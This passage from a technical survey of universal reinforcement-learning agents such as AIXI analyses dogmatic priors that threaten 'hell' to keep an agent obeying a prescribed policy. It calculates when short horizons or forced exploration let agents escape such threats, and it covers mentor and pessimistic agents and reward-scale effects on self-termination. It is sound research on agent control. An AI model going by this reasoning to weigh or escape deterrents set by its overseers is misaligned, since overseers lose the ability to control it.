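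A stronger slant only postpones the escape. Suppose the ordinary mixture gives the true environment an initial weight of $2^{-10}$. The argument behind Hutter's error bound shows that each wrong guess removes at least $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,2^{-10}$ from a total that starts at about one half. The agent therefore makes at most about 103,000 wrong guesses with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and at most about a million with $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

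### A slightly longer horizon

An agent that counts the next two steps equally also meets stretches without reward. At step 4 its window covers steps 4 and 5, where $\pi$ is wrong both times, so it has nothing to lose by departing. (It may still stay if it thinks that a departure would work better at step 5. By then its window includes the reward at step 6, so it puts the departure off again, and this can go on forever.)

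A window of three steps always contains exactly one reward, so obeying is always worth 1/3. For longer windows, the lowest value is 1/5, for a five-step window that starts just after a reward. Once it has learned the pattern, any agent that looks three or more steps ahead will therefore keep obeying under a prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Under geometric discounting, obeying is worth least just after a reward, when the next one is two steps after the current step. Its value there is

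$$(1-\gamma)(\gamma^2+\gamma^5+\gamma^8+\dots) = \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2}$$

This is positive for every positive $\gamma$, and a dogmatic prior with any smaller $\varepsilon$ keeps the agent following $\pi$. In the version of the prior from Leike's thesis, every environment has a copy that behaves the same until the agent departs from $\pi$ and then becomes hell. The copies together have weight $1-\varepsilon$, and the ordinary mixture has the remaining $\varepsilon$. This biases the prior against the ordinary mixture by $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of program length.

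| Discount factor | Lowest value of obeying | Bias that is enough, in bits | Deterrence threshold if hell starts at the departing step | Deterrence threshold if hell starts one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 0.86 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 6.8 | 0.991 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0.9999 | none |

The thresholds assume the strongest possible temptation, an agent that expects to guess every bit correctly after a safe departure.

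A sufficiently biased prior can deter an agent with any positive discount factor $\gamma$, but the required bias grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 0. For small $\gamma$, each halving of $\gamma$ adds about two bits to the required bias. At $\gamma = 0$ no finite bias works, which is Leike and Hutter's exception.

The figures hold once the agent has learned the pattern. Before that, the agent may underestimate the value of $\pi$, and the theorem's condition depends on the value the agent *believes* obedience has. Meulemans and colleagues state the condition in terms of $\pi$'s value in the true environment, which is equivalent only after the agent has learned. If the ordinary mixture starts with a weight of $2^{-10}$ on the true environment, the believed value is always at least $2^{-10}$ times the true one, so ten extra bits are enough for the early steps.

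### Immediate and later punishment

The last column of the table shows how much depends on when hell begins. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the departing step itself already pays 0. If hell started one step later, a correct guess would still earn its reward at the departing step, and departing would be worth at least $1-\gamma$. A threat that is certain to be true then deters the agent only if

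$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2} \ge 1-\gamma$$

which requires a $\gamma$ of at least about 0.755. Below that, no prior can keep the agent obedient through fear of such a hell. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the delay hardly matters, because one step carries only 1% of the agent's weight.

A one-step agent ignores any punishment that begins at the next step, even if the punishment is real. If the punishment takes away the current step's reward, the agent can ignore it only if obeying would also have earned nothing at that step.

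### How a dogmatic prior can hold a one-step agent

In the every-third-bit example, obeying regularly earns nothing. Leike and Hutter's remark fails for policies that always have something to lose.

Suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability 2/3, and $\pi$ always guesses 0. Obeying $\pi$ then earns an average of 1/3 per step, while under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, departing is worth at most 0.0099. A one-step agent that has learned these odds keeps guessing 0 and is wrong two thirds of the time, although always guessing 1 would be wrong only one third of the time. A less extreme belief would also deter it, because a safe departure is worth 2/3, which puts the deterrence threshold at 1/2.

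A run of early misses could convince the agent that guessing 0 never earns reward, and so lead it to depart. A small enough $\varepsilon$ makes this unlikely. The probability that the true environment's weight in the ordinary mixture ever falls to a given fraction of its starting value is at most that fraction. If the weight starts at one in a thousand and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the probability that the agent ever departs is at most about 0.3%. This prior has a bias of 20 bits.

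The same thing happens in a bandit problem. If one arm always gives a reward of 1/3 and another gives 1, a prior that is dogmatic about the first arm can keep a one-step agent on it forever. The horizon makes no difference, because obeying is worth 1/3 whether the agent looks ahead one step or a thousand.

This is consistent with Hutter's theorem about AIXI with a horizon of 1, which covers only deterministic, computable sequences with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess therefore earns 0, the same as hell, so an agent that has learned that $\pi$ is about to guess wrongly risks nothing by departing from it. If wrong guesses earned 0.1, the prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ could keep the agent following $\pi$ even on a deterministic sequence, because hell would then give less reward than a wrong guess.

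So Leike and Hutter are right about the sequences the theorem covers, but "no threat of hell" is too strong as a general claim about one-step agents.

### What a short horizon costs

Hutter wrote that a horizon of 1 "definitely does not suffice" for problems harder than sequence prediction, and he never proposed it for AIXI in general.

His example is a search for the lowest value of an unknown function. The agent can try two inputs, 0 and 1, and each has a fixed value of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The agent tries input 0 and gets a value of 2. Input 1 has an expected value of 2.5, which is worse, so a one-step agent keeps trying input 0 forever and never discovers whether input 1 has a value of 1.

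Trying input 1 worsens the agent's expected result by 0.5 at that step. With probability 1/4 it reveals a value of 1, which improves the result by 1 at every later step, an expected improvement of 0.25 per step. The test is therefore worthwhile if more than three steps remain, counting the test itself, or, under geometric discounting, if $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3. Hutter reports a proof that an agent with a universal prior over such functions tries every input if there are finitely many inputs and its horizon is long enough.

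Even rewarding an agent for gathering information may not help if its horizon is too short. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares agents that plan only for reward with agents that also value reducing their uncertainty. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both kinds behaved identically, making about two observations on a bandit task and about six on a diagnosis task. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agents that valued information succeeded more often, by 22 percentage points on the bandit task and 7 on the diagnosis task. On a third task, with only one way to observe, both kinds succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor. How far ahead an agent must look therefore depends on how many observations it needs before they become useful.

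### Why planning less far ahead can help

Short horizons have another advantage that doesn't involve threats. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor used to measure success, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, from the one the agent uses for planning, $\gamma$. Their agent estimates a model of a Markov decision process from data and then plans as if the model were exactly right. They show that the agent can earn more, measured by $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, if it plans with a smaller $\gamma$.

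Their explanation is overfitting. The more policies the planner can choose from, the more easily it picks one that looks good only because of errors in the model. For a given set of rewards, they count the policies that would be best under at least one possible set of transitions between states. At $\gamma = 0$ there is only one such policy (barring ties), which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. No policy drops out of this set as $\gamma$ rises, and for $\gamma$ close enough to 1 the set contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, this is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

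The set can only grow because a patient agent in a slower world ranks policies as a less patient agent does in a faster one. For example, suppose every transition is changed so that the agent stays where it is with probability 0.89. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ then ranks policies as an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ did before the change.

The planning loss is the largest amount, over all starting states, by which the agent's policy falls short of the best one. Suppose that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and has seen $n$ random outcomes of each action in each state. Let $N_\gamma$ be the number of policies in the set above. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the planning loss is at most

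$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A|N_\gamma}{\delta}}$$

The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards and falls to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the cost of errors in the model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as the data accumulate. (The first term is a worst case. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit this cost when the model is accurate.)

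An original simplification shows how the two terms balance. Write $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the planning horizon, which is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$. If $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound becomes

$$H_{\text{eval}} - H + 2cH^2$$

where $c$ is the square root in the second term. Treating $c$ as constant, the best horizon is $1/(4c)$, so doubling it takes four times as much data. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, 10 states, 2 actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $N_\gamma$ at its maximum of 1,024, the best horizon is about 3 steps for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 30 steps for $n = 100{,}000$.

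The bound is about 98 and 85 in these two cases, and no policy could lose more than 100, so we can learn little from it about the size of the loss.

The experiments are better evidence that the effect matters in practice. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random processes with 10 states and 2 actions and set $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to 0.99. The agent learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of random actions, each 10 steps long. The average best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 even with 50 runs. The best value also tended to rise within almost every individual process.

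They found the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. It did best at an intermediate depth, which increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

No fixed discount factor $\gamma$ did best for every amount of data. Choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate policy on data held back from the planner, did nearly as well as the best fixed value each time. Jiang and colleagues warn that this test can be biased when little data is held back.

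Later work agrees with the main finding. In *POMRL* (2022), which studies learning across related tasks, the best planning discount factor rose with more data and with more weight on a correct prior model. *Certified World Models* (2026) reports a similar peak for a simulated two-jointed arm. Planning with two learned models worked best at 41 and 78 steps ahead and failed completely from 164 steps on. This is a single task, and the paper calls the experiment inconclusive because its method for setting the depth in advance did not beat a well-tuned fixed depth.

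These results don't carry over directly to AIXI. A Bayesian agent already averages over the models it considers possible, so by its own beliefs it can't gain by planning with a smaller $\gamma$ than the one in its objective. A shorter horizon can help if the agent's prior is misleading, as a dogmatic prior is. But the data in Jiang and colleagues' main experiments came from random actions, whereas AIXI chooses its own. A shorter horizon gives it less reason to test what it doesn't know.

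The distinction between planning and evaluation discount factors also applies to threats. Suppose a designer evaluates rewards at $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ but makes the agent plan with $\gamma = 0.5$. In the every-third-bit example with hell starting one step later, the agent departs however likely it considers the threat. By the designer's standard, departing is right only if the threat's probability is below 0.68.

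## Forced exploration, and its danger where the punishment is real

A short horizon frees an agent from false threats by making it ignore later punishments, including real ones. Another remedy leaves the horizon unchanged and makes the agent explore, so that it eventually tests any belief that might be reducing its reward. The two best-known agents of this kind are BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, and Thompson sampling. Both can overcome a dogmatic prior, but they have to test a threat to find out whether it is false.

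### BayesExp

BayesExp adds an exploration rule to a Bayes-optimal agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) describe Leike's revised version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

1. The agent looks for the policy that it expects to teach it most over the coming effective horizon. It measures this by information gain, which is how far the new evidence would move its posterior weights.
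2. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold, the agent follows that policy for the whole stretch, whatever reward it expects. The threshold falls towards 0 as the agent ages.
3. Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward and then checks again.

The test has to last a whole effective horizon because a policy's value depends on everything that happens within that horizon. A shorter test could end just before the reward or punishment that determines whether the policy is worth following.

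Suppose an agent is 99% sure that departing from its current policy leads to hell, and this is all it has left to learn. One departure would settle the question, so the expected information gain is the entropy of its belief, about 0.08 bits. If the threshold at step $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$ bits, the agent departs at step 154. If it believed there was only a one-in-a-million chance that departing was safe, it would depart after about 2.2 billion steps. A more dogmatic belief delays the departure, but the agent eventually departs unless it is completely certain.

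The agent must start with a prior of finite entropy, so it has a finite amount to learn. With 100 bits of entropy and a threshold of 0.01 bits, it expects fewer than 10,000 stretches of exploration. These become rarer over time, and between them the agent has nearly accurate beliefs about all courses of action. BayesExp is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal. But it makes no random choices, so Lattimore's impossibility result implies that this can hold in all computable environments only if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

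### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study a simpler rule in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent samples an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then samples again. The small share $\varepsilon$ that defines the horizon shrinks towards 0 over time.

An original example shows why the agent keeps each draw for so long. A lock opens after ten presses in a row. The first nine presses give a reward of 0, every step from the tenth press on gives 1, and not pressing gives 0.5. The agent has $\gamma = 0.99$ and believes with probability 0.99 that the lock never opens. If it keeps each draw for 459 steps, each draw has a 1/100 chance of leading it to make all ten presses. If it drew again at every step, it would need to draw a lock that opens ten times in a row,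 which has probability $10^{-20}$.

The first proposal to use Thompson sampling in general environments, from 2010, did draw again at every step. Its convergence proof needed a finite class of environments and strong assumptions about how similar they are and how the posterior behaves. Leike and colleagues need only a countable class that contains the true environment $\mu$. Their proof that the expected gap in value goes to 0 has three steps:

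1. Thompson sampling is itself a policy, and a Bayesian agent learns to forecast the results of the policy it follows.
2. The sampler has a positive chance of drawing any environment that keeps some posterior weight, even twice in a row. Its forecasts must therefore also become accurate for the best policy of each such environment.
3. Suppose the agent now draws the environment $\rho$. Up to a small error, $\rho$ and $\mu$ agree on the value of $\rho$'s best policy and on the value of $\mu$'s best policy. In $\rho$, the first of these is worth at least as much as the second, so in $\mu$ it is nearly as good as the best.

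The second step fails for an ordinary Bayesian agent, which never follows the policies it has rejected.

### A sampler that is 99% sure of hell

This original calculation uses the same belief in hell to show how long a Thompson sampler takes to test a threat. Obeying gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Departing gives 0.75 at every step forever if the threat is false and 0 forever if it is true. A Bayesian agent is deterred when its belief in the threat exceeds 1/3, so at a belief of 0.99 it obeys forever.

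With probability 0.99, the sampler draws the environment with hell and obeys for a whole effective horizon. Obedience produces no evidence about the threat, so the next draw has the same odds. With probability 0.01, it draws the safe environment, disobeys immediately, and learns from the first reward which environment it is in. On average, it obeys for 99 effective horizons before it first disobeys.

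| Discount factor | Steps per draw ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) | Average steps before the first departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 693 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 4,356 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 45,441 |

A patient agent therefore stays afraid for longer, because it commits to each draw for longer. (The table holds $\varepsilon$ fixed. Letting it shrink, as the theorem requires, lengthens the wait.) Under quadratic discounting with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the effective horizon equals the agent's age, so the agent draws at ages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its chance of having departed reaches one half only at the 69th draw, at an age of about $3 \times 10^{20}$ steps. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't bound the wait. Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible for classes this large.

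By its own beliefs, the sampler makes a mistake each time it departs. It gives up 0.5 for a gamble worth 0.0075.

### When regret grows more slowly than time

Regret is the expected undiscounted reward the agent loses over its first $m$ steps compared with the best policy for the true environment. If the threat is false, the sampler with $\gamma = 0.9$ loses 0.25 at each of about 4,356 steps, an average regret of about 1,089, and then loses nothing, so its regret per step goes to 0. The Bayesian agent's regret grows by 0.25 at every step forever.

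If the threat is true, the sampler's regret grows by 0.5 at every step after it departs. Yet it still counts as asymptotically optimal.

Leike proves that an agent whose expected gap goes to 0 has regret that grows more slowly than time, provided that the environment is recoverable, meaning that the lasting effect of even the worst early behaviour fades, and that the discount function meets three conditions:

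- every step has a positive weight;
- the weights never increase;
- for every $\varepsilon$, the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

The last condition connects discounted value with undiscounted regret. A small gap in value limits the agent's losses over roughly one effective horizon, so it limits the total over $m$ steps only if that horizon is short compared with $m$. Quadratic discounting fails this condition. Geometric discounting meets it, but its fixed horizon makes recoverability harder to satisfy. The discount function with weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ avoids both problems.

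### Exploring at random

An apparently even simpler rule is to take a random action now and then, but this can fail if the rate of random actions falls over time. Suppose an agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and a clue is visible only if it explores at any of steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On average, the agent explores at one of these steps in its whole life, and it has a 29% chance of never doing so.

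Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, keep the exploration rate constant. Their agent, AIQI, is model-free, meaning it doesn't model the environment or plan ahead. For each available action, it predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action and then continues in its usual way. It learns these predictions from its own past returns, using a Bayesian mixture of predictors. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest prediction, and with probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random, so at every step each action has a probability of at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions.

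Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, suitable settings keep the gap in value to at most $\varepsilon$ in the long run, with probability 1. Guaranteeing this for tolerances below 1/4 requires a randomised policy. They also assume a "grain of truth", meaning that the class of predictors contains the true distribution of AIQI's returns, which itself depends on AIQI's behaviour. This assumption can be satisfied by a known construction with reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device.

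The effective horizon enters through $H$. AIQI ignores rewards beyond $H$ steps, so $H$ must contain all but a tiny share of the discount weight. AIQI also learns each return only after $H$ steps have passed, so it uses $N$ predictors in rotation, each trained on every $N$th step, with $N$ somewhat larger than $H$. For a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem's conditions give these values:

| Discount factor | Highest exploration rate $\tau$ | Prediction horizon $H$ | Smallest $N$ |
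|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 66 | 104 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 917 | 1,307 |

A patient AIQI must look further ahead and explore less often, since a random action at the wrong time can spoil a long plan. Long tests therefore become extremely rare. With two actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the chance of ten random presses in a row on the lock is about $10^{-43}$. The proof still holds because it only needs to cover deviations up to a fixed length, each of which keeps a fixed positive probability. Kim and Lee extend the result to other discount functions only where the weights fall faster than some geometric sequence, which keeps the effective horizon bounded.

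AIQI explores regardless of what it believes, so it would still depart even if it became certain of hell, whereas a Thompson sampler with that certainty never would. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, AIQI takes the fatal action by chance once in 2,000 steps on average, and has less than a 1% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this risk lowers its value before the fall from 0.5 to about 0.4975, a drop well within the tolerance of 0.1.

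### Why curiosity ends in the trap

Cohen and colleagues prove that the danger extends to any strongly asymptotically optimal agent if the true environment has no heaven, meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. They call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring and a computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps from that situation, causes the event with at least some fixed positive probability. For such an agent, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense.

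If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer reach any destructive state has lost much of its power to act. They compare it to a psychiatric hospital taking pens away from its patients.

The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent tries everything. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, but the agent only seven times responds by following some computable policy for ten steps. A second computable environment behaves identically until the agent completes an eighth attempt, then sends it to heaven. The agent gets the same percepts in both environments, so it never makes the eighth attempt in the second and keeps missing a value of 1, which contradicts strong optimality. The agent must therefore repeat every such policy infinitely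 often, including the ones that might destroy it. If each attempt is fatal with probability 0.01, the agent survives 100 attempts with probability 0.37 and 1,000 attempts with probability 0.00004.

This reverses the dogmatic prior, which makes the agent fear that any departure leads to hell. The agent now has to allow for the possibility, however improbable, that any action leads to heaven.

For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only events for which the opportunity recurs in a positive share of all steps. The no-heaven assumption also depends on the discount function. For a one-step agent, a single certain reward of 1 has a value of 1, so an environment that keeps offering such rewards violates the assumption. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes about 459 rewards of 1 in a row to reach a value of 0.99, so the assumption excludes fewer environments for a patient agent. Cohen and colleagues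 state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even in environments with a heaven.

Theorists already knew that agents designed to keep regret low in ergodic environments fall into traps if there are any. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but agents that meet it also fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

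Discounting can make the danger look small in the agent's own valuation. If the threat in the earlier example is real, the Thompson sampler with $\gamma = 0.9$ will enter hell with probability 1. But each stretch carries a risk of only 1%, and the agent gives little weight to later stretches. By an original calculation, its policy has a value of 0.495, compared with 0.5 for obeying forever. A designer using a discount factor of 0.9999 would value the same behaviour at 0.15.

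### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can also let a mentor explore for it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which maximises expected reward under its own beliefs and explores only by handing control to a mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from watching. If the effective horizon stays bounded, then with probability 1 Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control goes to 0.

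An experiment compared Mentee with BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. An agent that fell into a trap received −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and the other three agents, and handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps.

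The test favors Mentee, because the mentor has exactly the knowledge the other agents lack. Mentee also has no general guarantee of safety, since it can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes the path is safe.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this second risk with an agent that assumes the worst. At each step:

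1. It lists the candidate environments from the most to the least probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fixed level $\beta$, such as 0.95.
2. It values each policy by the worst result in any environment on the list, and selects the policy with the best worst case.
3. It draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs. If the mentor would do better in that environment than the agent's own worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over if every policy has a worst case of 0.

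An original calculation shows that this changes the deterrence threshold for the threat of hell to $1-\beta$. If hell has a posterior weight of at least $1-\beta$, the list must include it, and departing then has a worst case of 0. At $\beta = 0.95$, a 5% belief in hell deters the agent, however much it could gain by departing. The discount factor makes no difference as long as hell starts at the departing step. Even a one-step agent obeys, because Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The same assumption rules out the escape in the every-third-bit example, where the agent regularly had no reward to lose.

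Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that the agent's environment models are powerful enough to detect. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, other than through an action the mentor chose, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The proof uses a copy of the true environment in which every reward is 0 once $E$ happens, and $c_E$ is the weight of that copy relative to the original. Like the hell in a dogmatic prior, the copy fits all the evidence until $E$ happens, so it stays on the list if $\beta$ is high enough. The agent then avoids $E$ without having to be told what $E$ is or why it would be bad.

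The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ are both $2^{-10}$, keeping the risk below 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be about one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with more weight on the true environment. If this raised $w(\mu)$ to 0.5, $1-\beta$ could be about one in 200,000.

As with Mentee, the pessimistic agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of a query goes to 0. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns that both actions are safe and chooses heads more than half the time.

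Whether the pessimist ever learns that a threat is false depends on how the mentor behaves. Suppose the earlier agent, which is 99% sure of hell and has $\beta = 0.95$, thinks the mentor is equally likely to always depart or always obey. It asks the mentor only after drawing both the safe environment and the departing mentor. If it draws its random margin uniformly between 0 and 2, one of the distributions Cohen and Hutter allow, it asks about once in 1,600 steps. The agent learns that the threat was false if the mentor then departs safely, but if the mentor obeys, the agent concludes that this mentor always obeys and stops asking.

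Watching a mentor helps some agents less than others. Kim and Lee show that AIQI can draw the wrong lesson from a mentor's record. In their example, repeating one action throughout an episode earns the highest reward, but starting with it and then switching earns nothing. If the mentor usually starts with that action and then switches, AIQI learns that it is a bad start and avoids it, even though AIQI could keep repeating it and earn the highest reward.

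### No safe evidence

Obedience cannot reveal whether a threat is real, so an agent that learns only from its own actions is equally likely to have disobeyed by any given step whether the threat is real or false. An agent that is sure to disobey eventually will escape a false threat, but it will enter hell if the threat is real. If it never disobeys, it avoids hell but loses reward forever when the threat is false. As in HeavenHell, lowering the risk of hell raises the risk of obeying a false threat forever, and vice versa.

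| Agent with a 99% belief in hell | If the threat is false | If the threat is true |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | obeys forever and loses 0.25 per step | obeys and stays safe |
| Thompson sampling | departs in the end and earns 0.75 | departs in the end and earns 0 |
| Pessimist whose mentor knows the truth | departs after the mentor does | obeys and stays safe |
| Pessimist whose mentor never departs | obeys forever and loses 0.25 per step | obeys and stays safe |

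Forced exploration is most justified where mistakes are recoverable, because a false belief can reduce the agent's reward forever, while a test loses only a limited amount. Forced exploration also protects the agent from an unlucky prior. The Bayesian agent in the table obeys regardless of whether its 99% credence comes from evidence or from the programming language chosen to define its prior.

The case for caution is strongest where a single mistake is final, because later learning cannot make up for it. But Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, who found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good in practice. Their own agent considers only the more probable environments, but the theorem gives strong protection only when $\beta$ is so close to 1 that the agent rules out very few environments.

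A mentor can tell the two cases apart only by knowing something the agent does not. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. They hope that by the time this protection ends, the child can judge which unknown risks are too dangerous to investigate.

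## Death, reward scale and what counts as a punishment

Hell deters an agent only because the agent could get more reward elsewhere. If every other course of action gave a reward of −1 at each step, an agent would head for a state that gave 0 forever. Adding a constant to all rewards usually doesn't change an agent's choices, because the rewards in hell change by the same amount as the rewards everywhere else. AIXI is an exception because some of the environments it considers can stop producing percepts, and after that there are no more rewards to add the constant to.

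### Missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI's candidate environments are programs, and a program may output some percepts and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all the programs that do this, so AIXI's class of environments has to include them. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. For example, an environment might give probability 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 0, which leaves 0.1 missing.

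In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's chance of dying at that step. A policy chooses an action after each percept, so an agent that receives no percept never acts again.

They then show that this kind of death is equivalent to a state with reward 0 forever. Any environment with missing probability can be copied with one extra percept that has reward 0, gets exactly the missing probability, and repeats forever once it has appeared. The probabilities in the copy sum to 1, and every policy has the same value in both environments because the extra percept only adds zeros. Death is therefore formally the same as hell, so the hell in a dogmatic prior could be replaced by a program that stops producing percepts when the agent first departs from the prescribed policy. With rewards from 0 to 1, the agent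 would still obey.

The equivalence assumes that rewards earned before death still count toward the agent's value. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines an older definition of AIXI's value that counts rewards only in futures that never end. In the paper's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$ once and the environment continues without further reward. The older definition assigns the first action a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second.

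By an original calculation, this removes the effect of delay on deterrence. Suppose the agent gets $v$ per step, can take a one-off gain $g$, and dies $d$ steps later if the threat is true. Under the older definition, its deterrence threshold is

$$w^* = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{v+(1-\gamma)\,g}$$

for every $d$. With $v = 0.5$, $g = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.2 even if death is a thousand steps away, because dying then would cancel all the reward earned before it. The newer definition counts those rewards, and the rest of this section uses it.

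### How a constant can turn a threat into an offer

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. In both cases the agent gets 0 for being dead, which is the worst possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1 but the best on a scale from −1 to 0.

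An original example shows what happens between these extremes. Obeying gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Departing gives 0.75 per step if the threat is false, but the agent dies at once if the threat is true. The designer adds a constant to every reward the agent can receive. The last column is for an agent that would go to hell instead of dying, where it would still receive percepts and the constant would apply too.

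| Constant added | Obeying | Safe departure | Deterrence threshold, death | Deterrence threshold, hell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | none | 0.33 |

In the last row, departing is worth $-0.25(1-w)$, which rises as the agent becomes surer of the threat. The threat can even make the agent depart when it otherwise would not. If a safe departure were worth only 0.3 on the original scale, the agent would have no reason to depart. Subtracting 1 makes obeying worth −0.5 and departing worth $-0.7(1-w)$, so the agent departs once it gives death a probability above about 0.29.

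The same problem arises in ordinary reinforcement learning when tasks can end at different times. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) discusses programs that learn rewards from human preferences, which may leave a constant undetermined. The choice of constant can decide whether ending the task is desirable. One solution is to treat every ending as an endless series of steps with reward 0, which fixes the constant. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that this assumes people see no value in the time after the end, which may be wrong if the agent could then start another rewarding task.

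Martin and colleagues suggest that the reward scale could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, and nobody would have to specify a forbidden act in advance. They present this tentatively because a suicidal agent is itself a risk and would need a relatively safe way to shut itself down. Their two theorems also don't cover what an agent would do while still learning which actions are fatal.

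### Discounting as a chance of survival

Suppose an agent doesn't discount but survives each step with probability $\gamma$, whatever it does. It will be alive to collect a reward $k$ steps ahead with probability $\gamma^k$, so the reward's expected value is $\gamma^k$ times its size. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) states this as an exact equivalence between a geometrically distributed lifetime and geometric discounting. An agent that expects to die soon is therefore as hard to deter with a late punishment as an impatient one.

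*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the equivalence to explain why engineers need discount factors very close to 1. Its example is a process that takes one step per hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.999998.

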